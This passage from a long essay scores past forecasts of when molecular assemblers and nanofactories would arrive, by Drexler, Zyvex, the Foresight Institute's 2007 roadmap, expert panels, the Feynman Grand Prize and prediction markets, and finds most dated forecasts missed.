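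Drexler also defended ambitious targets. A five-year Japanese project to build molecular systems that would organise and repair themselves ended without producing any. Drexler thought it had still been right to aim high, because the goal had steered money towards better research. He complained that Americans were afraid to set such goals because critics would come back two years later and declare failure. This is a good argument for judging a research programme by its direction, but it does not excuse an inaccurate forecast date, which people may use to plan their savings or policies.

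### Dates after 1992

In 1993 *Wired* published a forecast of "remarkable results around 2015" from trends in miniaturisation, and later readers have sometimes been unsure who wrote it. The predictions database at Elon University lists it as a direct quotation from Drexler, one of 100 prominent people in technology whom Jeff Greenwald had asked to help choose the wonders of the modern technical world. Drexler wrote that devices would shrink to the size of molecules and that switching one would take about as much energy as a molecular vibration contains. A million supercomputers of the day, built from such devices, could then fit in a pocket.

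The passage extrapolates the shrinking of electronic components, as many people were doing at the time, and does not mention assemblers, so it should be scored as a forecast about electronics. By 2015 a group in Sydney had made a laboratory transistor whose working part was a single phosphorus atom, which is a hit if laboratory devices count. But Drexler was writing about an industrial trend, and as a forecast about manufactured devices the passage was wrong. In 2015 the transistors in commercial chips still had parts containing thousands of atoms, and the fastest computer, China's Tianhe-2, filled a hall and was less than a million times as fast as the best machine of 1993.

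In 1994 Drexler said that people counting on the benefits should plan on 20 years, while people who feared that a competitor would get there first should plan on 10. The Foresight Institute's *Changing the world with a nanofabricator that could make anything* calls this about the clearest statement on timing from its first decade. Both figures were meant to be cautious. They differ because someone relying on a cure suffers if it comes later than expected, while someone who fears a rival's weapon suffers if it comes earlier.

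The 10-year figure was a planning assumption, not a forecast. The 20-year figure is better evidence of what Drexler believed. For someone counting on the benefits, a date is conservative only if the technology will probably arrive sooner, so by calling 20 years conservative, he implied that he expected molecular manufacturing by 2014. The midpoint of the two figures is 15 years, which suggests that his central estimate had not changed since the Senate hearing. More than 23 years later, the Foresight Institute saw no sign that anyone was close to perfecting such a device, but did see progress towards early and very limited prototypes.

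Drexler also answered panels that *Wired* and *Extropy* ran in 1995, and those answers are best scored with the other panellists'. By the end of the decade, journalists were attributing longer timelines to him. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), for which he declined to be interviewed, reported that he had predicted assemblers would come to fruition "in a few decades," which is closer to *Engines* than to the testimony. He had always been more certain that the machines would be built than of the date, and in the speech the article describes, at a Foresight conference in November 1998, he insisted that there was no real debate about whether they would be built.

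In 1999, Yudkowsky attributed a date of 2013 to Drexler. That year does not appear in any of the statements above. It may come from adding the usual fifteen years to 1998, but that is only a guess. The attribution is too indirect to count as one of Drexler's forecasts, though it would be another miss if it were included.

In the letter that opens the 2006 edition of *Engines*, Drexler implied that progress would be quick but gave no date. He wrote that DNA technology and microelectronics had improved their basic capabilities more than a billionfold, and that the steps towards molecular manufacturing were of a similar sort and would "share this dynamism." Ray Kurzweil's endorsement, in the opening pages of the same edition, comes closer to a date, describing a clear roadmap "over the next couple of decades" to the full realisation of the idea, but it should not be counted as one of Drexler's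 forecasts.

*Radical Abundance*, Drexler's 2013 book, again argued from physical law and adds no dated forecast to the record. A blog post from the same year, *My Critique Of Drexler*, explains why this kind of argument can't supply one. Working out what physics allows shows where technology could end up, but little about how fast it will get there. Drexler's basic conclusions would be consistent with steady growth that reaches the limits of nanotechnology only after a few more centuries, or even with growth that slows tenfold and continues for millennia. The objection is hard to dismiss as mere scepticism because the post accepts much of his engineering. Drexler himself had made much the same point in 1986 and again to Gore.

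As of the end of 2026, Drexler's most recent figure on record seems to be the conditional estimate of a decade that he and Phoenix gave GiveWell in 2015.

### What he got right

*Engines* also forecast a worldwide system of linked documents, several years before the World Wide Web. Drexler credited the idea to others. Vannevar Bush had proposed a desk that linked pages of microfilm in 1945, Theodor Nelson had named the computer version "hypertext," and a group in California called Xanadu was trying to build it. In Drexler's description, a reader would point to a reference and see the document appear. Anyone could publish, and a growing network of machines could eventually become a world library. He expected it to fill with useful knowledge and with "even greater heaps of utter garbage," including advertising, ranting and lies. He also thought that within a few years the screen could be a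 lap-sized object like a book, with a cord to an information outlet.

Drexler's general picture was right, and few people outside computing had it in 1986, but he got several details wrong. He expected links to work in both directions, so that a reader of any page could find everyone who had commented on it. He thought this would speed up the correction of mistakes, because critics could attach a refutation directly to the claim. He also expected authors to collect automatic royalties. The Web became universal without any of these features. In 2006, Drexler acknowledged the most important gap, writing that readers still could not easily see the best criticisms of a controversial document and that the Web presented knowledge and nonsense "almost as equals."

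Drexler gave no year for the hypertext network, so his forecast counts as a successful description but not as a successful prediction of timing. In 1986 people could already buy the computers, screens and network connections that had to be combined for hypertext, but they could not buy any part of an assembler.

Drexler also deserves credit for foreseeing some of the early steps. Many scientists thought the folding problem ruled out his 1981 proposal for protein design, but William DeGrado's team at DuPont designed a protein from scratch in 1988. In the interview with Eisenhart, Drexler described a molecular device that would read a strand of DNA as it passed through and send the sequence to a computer. Companies now sell sequencers that do this with a protein pore, although they did not build the pore by positioning molecules, the method he had proposed.

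### The scores

The table applies the five-part test to each statement about assemblers or molecular manufacturing. The *Wired* passage is missing because it was about electronics.

| Statement | Date it implies | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986: will sweep the world in ten to fifty years | 1996–2036 | Open | Open |
| 1992, Senate: fifteen years "would not be surprising" | 2007 | Unscorable; a miss if read as a date | The same |
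| 1992, Eisenhart: steps add up to fifteen years | 2007 | Miss, at low confidence | Miss, at low confidence |
| 1994: plan on 20 years if counting on the benefits | 2014 | Miss | Miss |
| 1994: plan on 10 years if fearing competitors | 2004 | Not a forecast | Not a forecast |
| 2006: "may arrive sooner than most would expect" | None | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| 2015, GiveWell: within a decade, given investment | 2025 | Void if the money never came | The same |

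The lenient rule hardly improves Drexler's record. Even if the Ottawa chains of May 2026 satisfy it, they came in time only for the range he gave in 1986, and that forecast was about a technology that would spread rapidly across the world.

The interview, the testimony and the 1994 advice should count as one miss, because they all give the same estimate of about fifteen years, which Drexler held from 1992 to 1994 and told people not to trust. On that count, one of his two scorable forecasts of molecular manufacturing has failed and the other has ten years left to run.

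## Forecasts by the Foresight Institute's circle, roadmaps and companies

Drexler was one person estimating dates he had little means of meeting, but other forecasters had a budget or a detailed plan. In 1997 a Texas software entrepreneur founded the company Zyvex to build an assembler, and in 2007 the Foresight Institute published a roadmap with a timetable for each stage. Zyvex missed every date it gave for an assembler. Large parts of the roadmap's first two stages have missed their deadlines, and its later stages run until 2032 and 2037.

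### Zyvex

Jim Von Ehr made his fortune by selling the company behind the drawing program FreeHand. A 1994 speech by Drexler won him over to molecular nanotechnology, and he started a company in the field himself after finding nobody else able to do it. McKay (2000) reports in *Lab Rat* that Von Ehr could put in $2 million a year indefinitely and believed an assembler could take ten to fifteen years. Counted from 1997, that means 2007 to 2012.

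This estimate deserves more weight than most because Von Ehr was supplying the money himself.

Zyvex ran into trouble at its first milestone. In 1999 the company and Washington University in St. Louis picked up single atoms with a scanning probe microscope, but they could not put them down with any precision. Von Ehr reorganised the company into three groups. Chemists worked on getting atoms to bond. Engineers tried to build the assembler's moving parts from MEMS, the tiny silicon machines found in airbag sensors. A third group tried to detect how single molecules responded to light, to find out whether the company was using the right building blocks. The engineers also had trouble getting their parts made, because the factories that could have made them were busy with chips for mobile phones.

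The planned budget also grew. Von Ehr had planned to spend $2 million to $3 million a year for ten years. According to the Foresight Institute's *Zyvex profiled by Forbes*, that became an effort to raise and spend $300 million over eight years, more than ten times as much per year. Zyvex Labs' list of press coverage includes an October 2002 article in the trade publication Small Times headed "Zyvex getting down to business; Nanobots? That's for another day."

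By early 2004 Zyvex's website called a high-throughput assembler "a very long-term project," in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. Zyvex had also settled on a definition of an assembler that was easier to meet: a user-controlled tool that could economically make molecularly precise, three-dimensional structures. The definition did not require the tool to make a wide range of products or its own parts.

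In March 2004 Von Ehr nevertheless announced a ten-year plan to build an assembler. Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who reported the announcement from a conference in South Carolina, wrote that Von Ehr seemed confident and admitted that he had revised an earlier, more ambitious plan. The announcement may be consistent with the website, because Zyvex expected prototypes with very limited output long before high-throughput machines. But no assembler existed by the end of 2014, even by the company's own definition.

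By then, Zyvex had spent considerable effort on "pick and place," in which a tip carries each molecule to its position, but it now favoured patterned atomic layer epitaxy. This method uses hydrogen lithography to control where new material grows on a crystal, and Zyvex thought it could make progress before anyone had a better tip.

Peterson's *Zyvex founder Jim Von Ehr* excerpts a later interview in which Von Ehr was confident of making simple, block-like objects within five years. He said he didn't feel comfortable making specific predictions about molecular manufacturing, but in the same sentence predicted "rudimentary molecular manufacturing systems in operation" by 2020. The lenient test is the right one for "rudimentary" systems, but no system had passed even that test by 2020.

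Zyvex came to sell products that were useful without an assembler. Von Ehr (2005), in *Assembly Pathway to Nanotechnology*, cited the company's several years of building and selling nanomanipulation tools. In 2006 he told D Magazine that atomically precise manufacturing would happen but that he didn't know what its important product would be. Von Ehr (2017), in *From Lab to Market*, listed manipulator tools and high-performance materials as the businesses Zyvex had commercialised and spun off. Zyvex Labs, which continues the original research, sells the hydrogen lithography machine.

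### Testimony to Congress

Ralph Merkle, who later joined Zyvex, was still at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto when he testified to a House science subcommittee on 22 June 1999. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999) reports that he compared the task to developing nuclear weapons or lunar rockets. He argued for government funding because few companies could fund the "years to decades" of work it would take. That range is too loose to score. His comparison is more informative, because the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s money and even Zyvex's enlarged plan was tiny by comparison.

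The chemist Richard Smalley, who later argued publicly with Drexler about assemblers, told the same hearing that a product might be 10 or 20 years away. He said a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company at that stage, when Zyvex was already two years old. Smalley was talking about nanotechnology in general, but his warning has held up better than Von Ehr's estimate.

In *Molecular Manufacturing*, her testimony to Congress on 9 April 2003, Foresight Institute president Christine Peterson suggested a fast, well-funded and highly focused project. She said, "Estimates are that such a project could reach its goal in 10-15 years," but did not say whose estimates they were. If the project had begun at once, those estimates would have put its completion between 2013 and 2018.

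Peterson wanted an early start for safety reasons. She argued that a project begun in 2003 would have to be large, so other countries could easily monitor it. As laboratory tools improved, smaller groups would be able to do the same work in places that were hard to monitor. But she also told the committee that such a project was unlikely to begin, because nobody would decide to pursue molecular manufacturing or pay for it without agreement that it was feasible. Semiconductor Digest reported that she asked for a review in which supporters and critics would present their cases to unbiased physicists.

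Congress did vote to fund nanotechnology that year. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2003) puts the sum at about $3.7 billion over four years, but the money was for nanoscale research of every kind, not for the focused project Peterson had described. Her condition was not met, so the forecast is void.

J. Storrs Hall was more cautious about dates, except in his answers to *Wired*. In 2010, as Foresight's president, he recalled that in 1989 the field expected to build machines at the atomic scale and use them to make more machines. He wrote, in a passage the Foresight Institute quotes, that the reality was "shaping up differently from the neat visions of those times."

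Hall and Robert Freitas also estimated that mature nanotechnology could replace every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week, according to Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing*. They were estimating how fast the machines could work once they exist, not when they will exist. Contrary Research itself considers precision manufacturing at the atomic level to be at least decades away.

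### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

The boldest forecast in this group came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Its executive director, Treder, wrote in *A Time to Prepare* (2005), without giving percentages, that general-purpose molecular manufacturing might become a reality by 2010, "likely will by 2015, and almost certainly will by 2020."

Treder's only condition was that the theory works, and he added that nobody had yet found a problem with it. Building the machine is the only conclusive way to show that the theory works, so this condition would excuse any failure of the forecast. Unlike Peterson, Treder did not make his dates depend on a funded project.

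This was a strong claim. If "likely" by 2015 means a probability of 70% and "almost certainly" by 2020 means 95%, that leaves 25% for 2016 to 2020 and 5% for later or never. Someone who held these views and saw 2015 pass without a nanofactory should still have put the probability of one by 2020 at 25/30, or about 83%.

In *Predicting the Future*, Treder (2006) repeated the 2015 and 2020 dates and said the centre had "solid grounds" for them. He also advised readers to trust predictions less the further ahead they look, and he welcomed a proposal for a public registry of predictions.

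About a year later Treder sounded less sure. The centre had organised an international team to write eight stories about how advanced nanotechnology might develop over the next 15 years. In the announcement, carried in ScienceBlog's *Scenario series depicts nanotech revolution*, he called that time frame "arguably optimistic," though "by no means outrageous." Counted from 2007, it ended in 2022, two years after the date he had earlier called almost certain. One of the stories, in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nano Tomorrows*, is titled "A Goal Postponed," although the centre stressed that none of them was a prediction.

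Phoenix's statements varied too. In August 2003 he had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take as little as ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). In an essay for Nanotechnology Now, he argued that nobody could give a sensible timeline for an assembler because too many things could delay it, many of them unrelated to technology. He discussed the technology's dangers with GiveWell (2014) sixteen months before the "likely" date, and the notes of the conversation list them among "longer-term concerns."

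Each statement gets the same verdict under strict and lenient scoring.

| Statement | Date it implies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Von Ehr, on founding Zyvex in 1997: ten to fifteen years to an assembler | 2007–2012 | Miss |
| Merkle, 1999: "years to decades" | None | Unscorable |
| Peterson, 2003: 10–15 years for a well-funded project | 2013–2018, with an immediate start | Void |
| Phoenix, 2003: within three decades | 2033 | Open |
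| Von Ehr, 2004: a ten-year plan for an assembler | 2014 | Plan missed; a miss at low confidence if read as a forecast |
| Treder, 2005: "might" by 2010 | 2010 | Unscorable |
| Treder, 2005 and 2006: "likely" by 2015 | 2015 | Miss |
| Treder, 2005 and 2006: "almost certainly" by 2020 | 2020 | Miss, at high confidence |
| Von Ehr, later interview: rudimentary systems by 2020 | 2020 | Miss |

All the missed forecasts come from two organisations, and the forecasts were not independent. Treder reported Von Ehr's ten-year plan in March 2004 and published his own dates in January 2005.

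### The 2007 Roadmap

By 2005 the Foresight Institute saw the lack of a clear path from existing laboratory work to a nanofactory as a major obstacle to its cause. It set out to map one with Battelle, a large research organisation, and the Waitt Family Foundation, the founding sponsor. More than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders took part over three years, according to the Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (2008). Drexler, Battelle's Alex Kawczak and Zyvex's John Randall led the technical work. Hall and Freitas contributed papers, but a notice at the front describes the projections as the personal opinions of individual contributors, so the timetable should not count as a forecast by either of them.

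Foresight Nanotech Institute and Battelle's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) describes two lines of development. One starts from scanning probe microscopes and moves from single tips to arrays of tips that build on crystal surfaces. The other starts from self-assembly, with proteins attached to chosen places on a DNA framework, each holding a working part such as a nanotube or a catalyst. The two lines meet at Level 2, in nanoscale machines that build solid objects from small molecules.

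The plan gives a range of years for each level, evidently counted from 2007.

| Level | Years allowed | Dates | What it requires | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 2–10 | 2009–2017 | Tip arrays that build layered crystals; self-assembled frameworks of about 10 million atoms with varied components | Tip arrays missed; frameworks reached the size |
| Level 1 | 5–15 | 2012–2022 | Tip arrays that build varied 3D structures; artificial polymer-building machines whose products form robust systems of about 100 million atoms | Tip arrays missed; polymer machines make only simple chains |
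| Level 2 | 10–25 | 2017–2032 | Nanoscale machines that build solids, with about a billion atoms per product | Open |
| Level 3 | 15–30 | 2022–2037 | Scalable arrays of these machines; products as complex as the ordinary goods of 2007 | Open |
| Level 3+ | 15–30 or more | From 2022, with no fixed end | Larger arrays that make products weighing about a kilogram | Unscorable |

Of the Roadmap's forecasts, those for self-assembly did best. In 2017 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich reported DNA structures of more than a billion daltons, or roughly 100 million atoms, ten times the Roadmap's size target for that year. But they were made almost entirely of DNA, while the Roadmap specified frameworks that organise many kinds of working part. David Leigh's molecular machine of 2013 also partly met Level 1, well before the 2022 limit, though its short chains are far from a robust system of 100 million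 atoms.

Scanning-probe work has fallen much further behind. Silicon Quantum Computing and the Ottawa team have made impressive progress with single instruments, but nobody has a tip array that builds varied three-dimensional structures.

The plan first reaches something like an assembler at Level 2, and Level 3 resembles a nanofactory. The earliest dates for both have passed. The date ranges are so wide that they overlap. Under the plan, Level 3 could have been arriving in 2022, or Level 1 could have been only just complete. Foresight Nanotech Institute and Battelle acknowledged that without concrete designs they could draw only limited conclusions about development times and costs.

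The Roadmap's summary includes a tighter date. Keeping up with Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, would require wider use of atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less," meaning by 2022. *How long?* (2008), an unsigned blog post, similarly extrapolates the trend to molecular manufacturing between 2010 and 2020. Both forecasts were based on when chipmakers would need the technology, not when anyone could supply it. Chipmakers could improve their chips by other means or let the trend slip, and the post's writer accepted that no law of nature guaranteed the schedule. In 2022 chipmakers were still printing their circuits with light.

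The Roadmap also departs from the strategy Peterson had put to Congress, which was a single fast, highly focused project. It recommends that governments back several promising paths, and it advises against a huge effort towards a result many years away. Private companies would begin with niche products, such as sensors and measurement standards, that need very little atomically precise material, and use the revenue to attempt harder ones. Zyvex was already trying something similar, and its experience suggests that a company can do well from its early products without getting much closer to the final one.

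### Where the plans stalled

The fifteen-year plan Drexler described in 1992, Zyvex's first plan and the scanning-probe half of the Roadmap all stalled because they lacked a reliable tool at the tip of a microscope. Zyvex ran into the problem in 1999, and by 2004 it had concluded that placing molecules one at a time would not be viable until someone made dependable, molecularly precise tools. In 2007 the Roadmap called for tips that could capture a molecule in a known configuration and transfer it. The Ottawa team published its method using such tools in 2025. Researchers had therefore run into the main obstacle by about 2000, and it took them another 25 years to get past it, even on a small scale.

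Anyone who followed Zyvex could see in 2000, seven years before Von Ehr's earliest date, that the plan was in difficulty and why. A single date cannot give this kind of early warning. Treder's timeline offered nothing to check before the end of 2015, since "might by 2010" rules nothing out.

Reaching a milestone is strong evidence for the final forecast only if it removes an obstacle to the next step. DNA frameworks passed the Roadmap's size target, but weak forces hold them together, and a bigger framework is not much closer to a machine that builds solids. The missing tip arrays therefore matter more than the large DNA structures, and Level 2 looks unlikely by 2032.

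The Roadmap's discussion of computer modelling helps explain why the final stages looked convincing. Rigid machines built from strong materials can be easy to model, but nobody can make them yet. The protein machines that researchers can already make are very hard to model. An engineer in 2007 could therefore analyse parts of a nanofactory with some confidence and still have no good way to estimate how long the intermediate steps would take.

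### Always twenty years away?

When the Roadmap project began, Ted Waitt, whose foundation sponsored it, said the promise of nanotechnology "has continued to be twenty years away for the past twenty years" (*Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap*, 2005). He thought the remedy was focused goals, milestones and a strong plan.

Thirteen years later, James Lewis, who had contributed to the Roadmap, raised the same doubt on the Foresight Institute's blog. Two writers had just revived a 2013 prediction by the science historian James Burke. Burke expected that kits for a self-copying "nano-fabricator" would start being distributed worldwide in 2040, and that everyone would have one by 2042. Lewis asked whether the arrival of atomically precise manufacturing "always appears to be about 20 years in the future." He suggested it might be time to re-examine the paths, progress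 and possible timelines.

Most forecasts in this group had horizons of ten to fifteen years rather than twenty. Zyvex offers the clearest test of Lewis's suspicion because Von Ehr gave successive estimates while trying to build an assembler. In 1997 he thought one was ten to fifteen years away, and in 2004 he had a ten-year plan to build it. Measured from the middle of his first range, the estimated time remaining fell by two and a half years over seven years of work.

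## Expert polls, prizes and prediction markets

Drexler, Von Ehr and Treder each chose what to forecast and how to word it, so their dates are hard to compare. In a poll, several people answer the same question at the same time, which can show whether the early dates came from one enthusiastic circle or from scientists more widely. *Wired* and the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* both ran polls in 1995, around the time the Foresight Institute announced its Feynman Grand Prize for nanoscale machines. All five assembler dates *Wired* collected have passed, and nobody has won the prize. Forecasting websites now host questions on the subject, but very few people have answered them.

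### Five answers to *Wired*

*Wired* asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would arrive. Two of them, Drexler and Hall, were committed advocates of assemblers. The others were Robert Birge, a chemist who worked on protein-based computer memory; Donald Brenner, a materials scientist who modelled how carbon atoms bond; and Richard Smalley, who had helped discover the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene.

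| Panellist | Date for an assembler | Years ahead | Chance of no assembler by the end of 2026, if the date meant even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 5 | 1% |
| Birge | 2005 | 10 | 12% |
| Hall | 2010 | 15 | 24% |
| Drexler | 2015 | 20 | 34% |
| Brenner | 2025 | 30 | 49% |

The mean forecast is 2011 and the median is 2010. Every forecast failed both the strict and the lenient test, though Brenner's missed the lenient one by only five months. The Ottawa team's four-carbon chains appeared in May 2026, after the year he predicted had ended.

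The median answer was fifteen years ahead, the same figure Drexler had given the Senate in 1992. Drexler's own answer was now twenty years, or 2015. That was close to the 2014 date he had called conservative the year before, so his answer is better counted as a restatement of that estimate than as a separate failed forecast.

A single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. The last column of the table assumes that each panellist meant the year by which an assembler was as likely as not to exist, and that the chance of one arriving was the same every year. On those assumptions, a forecaster whose date was *h* years ahead would have seen a 2^(−31/*h*) chance of there still being no assembler after 31 years. The average across the panel is 24%, so the five panellists should be somewhat surprised that there is no assembler in 2026, but only Smalley and perhaps Birge should be astonished.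 If they meant that they were nearly certain of an assembler by those years, the result is much worse for all of them.

Drexler and Hall, the advocates on the panel, gave dates that averaged between 2012 and 2013, while the three other scientists averaged 2010. The panel was too small for the difference to mean anything in itself, but the answers are evidence against the idea that only believers in Drexler's programme expected assemblers soon.

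Averaging the five forecasts did not help either, because all of them were too early and so their errors could not cancel. So far, the mean is about fifteen years too early and Brenner's answer is one year too early.

### What the five meant by an assembler

Smalley gave the earliest date, yet by September 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers of Drexler's kind were physically impossible. According to *Drexler Smalley Debate*, his conception of nanotechnology excluded them.

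In June 1999, when his date was at most eighteen months away, he told Congress that a nanotechnology product might take another 10 or 20 years. Either he had abandoned the forecast by then or he had never meant a programmable molecular factory by "assembler". A chemist in 1995 could reasonably have used the word for a laboratory technique that joins molecules in a chosen arrangement, and 2000 would have been a sensible date for that. Birge, who worked with proteins, may also have been thinking of something that assembles itself.

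This weakens the comparison between advocates and other scientists. If Smalley and Birge had in mind a machine that was easier to build than Drexler's, their early dates don't show that they were more optimistic than Drexler about the one he described.

Misunderstanding could also have pushed dates later. A panellist might have imagined a machine that could make anything, or one "literally building 'atom by atom'," which Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was an inaccurate popularisation of his idea. Either machine would have been harder to build than the one he proposed. So the 25-year gap between Smalley's and Brenner's dates could reflect different views about the pace of research, different ideas of the machine, or both.

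*Wired* also asked the panel about nanocomputers and cell repair, which need separate tests. Nobody has built a computer from individually positioned molecular parts, or a machine that enters a cell and repairs it. Any date for them up to 2025 is therefore a miss, and any date after 2026 cannot yet be scored. The result for cell repair is hard to dispute, but the result for nanocomputers depends on the definition, because computers with parts smaller than a hundred nanometres have been on sale for about twenty years.

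### The *Extropy* panel

*Extropy* printed its "Future Forecasts" in issue 15. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists seven panellists: the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge of the cryonics organisation Alcor, Drexler, the futurist FM-2030, the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo, and the magazine's editor, Max More.

This was close to an in-house exercise. Benford, Szabo and More wrote for *Extropy*, Miller had given it a long interview, and the issue that carried the forecasts also profiled FM-2030. Whether they agreed is some evidence of what transhumanists thought in 1995, but very little evidence of what anyone else thought.

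The panel considered much more than assemblers. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) introduced a retrospective on their answers and mentioned topics including indefinite lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters". Drexler reportedly came last in the grading. He is said to have predicted that 2026 would see fully developed assemblers, the revival of people frozen by cryonics organisations, minds copied into computers, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

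In June 2023 those forecasts still had three years left. They have now nearly expired, and none has come true. The first has not come true even under the lenient rule, because a four-carbon chain is not a fully developed assembler.

Last place is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, for two reasons. First, when none of the predicted events has happened, comparing dates favours whoever named the latest years, even if they did so out of ignorance or general pessimism. Second, the four failed predictions are closely connected. In *Engines*, reviving frozen patients depends on cell repair machines, which depend on assemblers, and assemblers were supposed to make spaceflight cheap. Someone who is wrong about assemblers will be wrong about most of the rest, so the number of errors depends on how many consequences of assemblers the magazine chose to list.

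One of Drexler's defenders has argued that if all of this happened within another thirty years, he would have been out by only a factor of two, which would be mostly a win. A critic replied by offering to eat a hat if more than one of the four came about in that time. The defence is fair as a judgement of Drexler's imagination but too generous about his dates, because someone who had planned a career or retirement around 2026 would not be helped if the predictions came true in 2056. Allowing a factor of two also gives longer forecasts a larger margin of error, so a thirty-year forecast could not be judged wrong for sixty years.

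### People with less at stake

Some groups mentioned nanotechnology without being chosen for their interest in it. In December 1996 the computer magazine *Byte* published predictions by eight well-known people in computing. Sullivan's mailing-list message *MEDIA* (1996) noted that three of them brought up nanotechnology: Marc Andreessen of Netscape, David Chaum of DigiCash and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Andreessen expected Moore's law to remain relevant through 2020 and then give way to a sudden improvement. Sullivan complained that *Byte* had cut the answers into snippets and arranged them in a table, which made it hard for anyone to avoid being superficial. The same criticism applies to *Wired*, which printed five predicted years without explanation.

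About ten years later the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, held a meeting on science and technology ten, twenty and fifty years ahead. A member of the Roadmap project attended and wrote it up for the Foresight Institute under the heading "IFTF predicts nanotech 50 years out." That forecast runs to the mid-2050s, so it is still open. Fifty years was much longer than any of *Wired*'s panellists had given, and more than three times the fifteen years that people working towards an assembler usually gave. One headline is thin evidence, but it suggests that professional forecasters with no project to promote expected a longer wait.

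In 2008, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked for probabilities of disaster by 2100 instead of arrival dates, so nobody can score the answers until then. The median estimates were a 25% chance that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology would kill at least a million people and a 5% chance that they would cause human extinction. Because the weapons would have to exist first, at least half of the respondents must have thought the technology had a 25% chance or better of arriving this century, if their answers were consistent. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most.

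### The Feynman Grand Prize

A prize needs more precise terms than a poll because its organisers have to decide who gets the money. To win the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, a team has to build two devices. Freitas and Merkle date the prize to November 1995, while the Foresight Institute gives 1996. Von Ehr, who was about to found Zyvex, and Marc Arnold, an entrepreneur from St. Louis, provided most of the money.

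- A robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide. It must follow instructions to any series of positions within a 50-nanometre cube, accurate to a tenth of a nanometre, and make at least a thousand such movements a second for a full minute.
- A calculating device that fits inside a 50-nanometre cube and correctly adds any two 8-bit numbers. It must deliver each answer as a pattern of tiny bumps on an atomically precise surface.

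The team must also supply at least 32 copies of each, which the judges may test to destruction. Neither device has to copy itself.

Size is the main obstacle. Hall worked out that an ordinary 8-bit adder takes 94 simple logic gates. If they shared the permitted cube equally, each gate would have a space about 11 nanometres across. The whole adder would have to be roughly as wide as a single transistor and its contacts on an advanced chip. The arm is no easier, because although the Ottawa microscope can match the required accuracy, the silicon pyramid at its centre is about 2,000 times the permitted height. A solid diamond cube 100 nanometres wide would contain about 176 million atoms, while the microscope's largest carbon pattern contains 18.

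The prize is still unclaimed, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes*. Its modest size hardly explains this, since Zyvex once planned to spend $300 million and such an arm would be worth far more than the prize to a team that could build it. The organisers asked for only two components of an assembler. Neither exists after three decades, which is clearer evidence about the state of the field than any disagreement over what counts as an assembler.

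Still, an engineer could reach the goal without qualifying for the prize. A large machine that built solid objects from molecules would meet much of the five-part test but lack the nanoscale arm that the rules require. The organisers based those rules on Drexler's design, but the laboratories that have come closest to the goal use instruments of ordinary size.

The institute has done much better at picking people. It also awards smaller annual prizes for theory and experiment, and two of the winners later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It honoured Fraser Stoddart in 2007, nine years before the Nobel committee did, and David Baker in 2004, twenty years before. Its judges evidently knew which research was important, but that knowledge did not give anyone in the field a reliable date for molecular assemblers.

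### Prediction markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed "idea futures" as a remedy for careless forecasts in *Extropy*, seven issues before the panel. People would bet on scientific and technical claims, and the market price would serve as a public estimate of the odds. Anyone with better information could profit by correcting that estimate. The proposal led to an early play-money website, later called the Foresight Exchange.

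Two current forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, have questions closely related to the molecular assembler. Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities or dates and earn points for accuracy, while Manifold users trade with play money.

The broadest is Metaculus' *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* Another, Metaculus' *When will the first medical treatment based on nanorobots happen?* (2023), is the nearest thing to *Wired*'s item on cell repair. A third question on Metaculus is about atomically precise manufacturing at one atom per second. On Manifold, traders can bet on *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*

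| Question | People | Latest figure found | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology proven feasible | 19 | 24% by 2030, 56% by 2040, 77% by 2050 | December 2024 |
| First medical treatment based on nanorobots | 10 | June 2034 | December 2024 |
| Atomically precise manufacturing at one atom per second | 3 | August 2045 | July 2026 |
| Atomically precise manufacturing systems before 2030 | 16 | 14% | November 2025 |

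The 19 people in the first row thought molecular nanotechnology would more likely than not be proven feasible by about 2038. The three in the third row did not expect a rate of one atom per second until 2045, and that rate is a million times slower than that of the assembler Drexler described in 1986. It is strange to expect proof of the whole technology about seven years before such a limited demonstration, unless "proven feasible" can mean a convincing calculation or a single reaction.

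The nanorobot question has the same weakness, because a folded DNA container that opens near a tumour might count and would need no assembler. The forecasters were also very unsure, putting a 25% probability on a date before March 2030 and 29% on one after the start of 2041.

Even the question about one atom per second may be ambiguous. Silicon Quantum Computing's nine qubit registers a second could already count under a generous reading, but a stricter judge would object that the company was only removing hydrogen at that speed.

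Some Manifold users have tried to close such gaps. The conditions in *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* include a match of at least 99.9% between the products' atomic structure and the design, a range of products from the nanoscale to a metre or more, and a cost of no more than $1,000 per kilogram. Each kilogram of machinery must also make a kilogram of products every three days. That is 72 times slower than the factory in *Nanosystems*, but for carbon it still requires placing about 2 × 10²⁰ atoms a second. These conditions clearly rule out a microscope, and few forecasts in the record have a test this exact.

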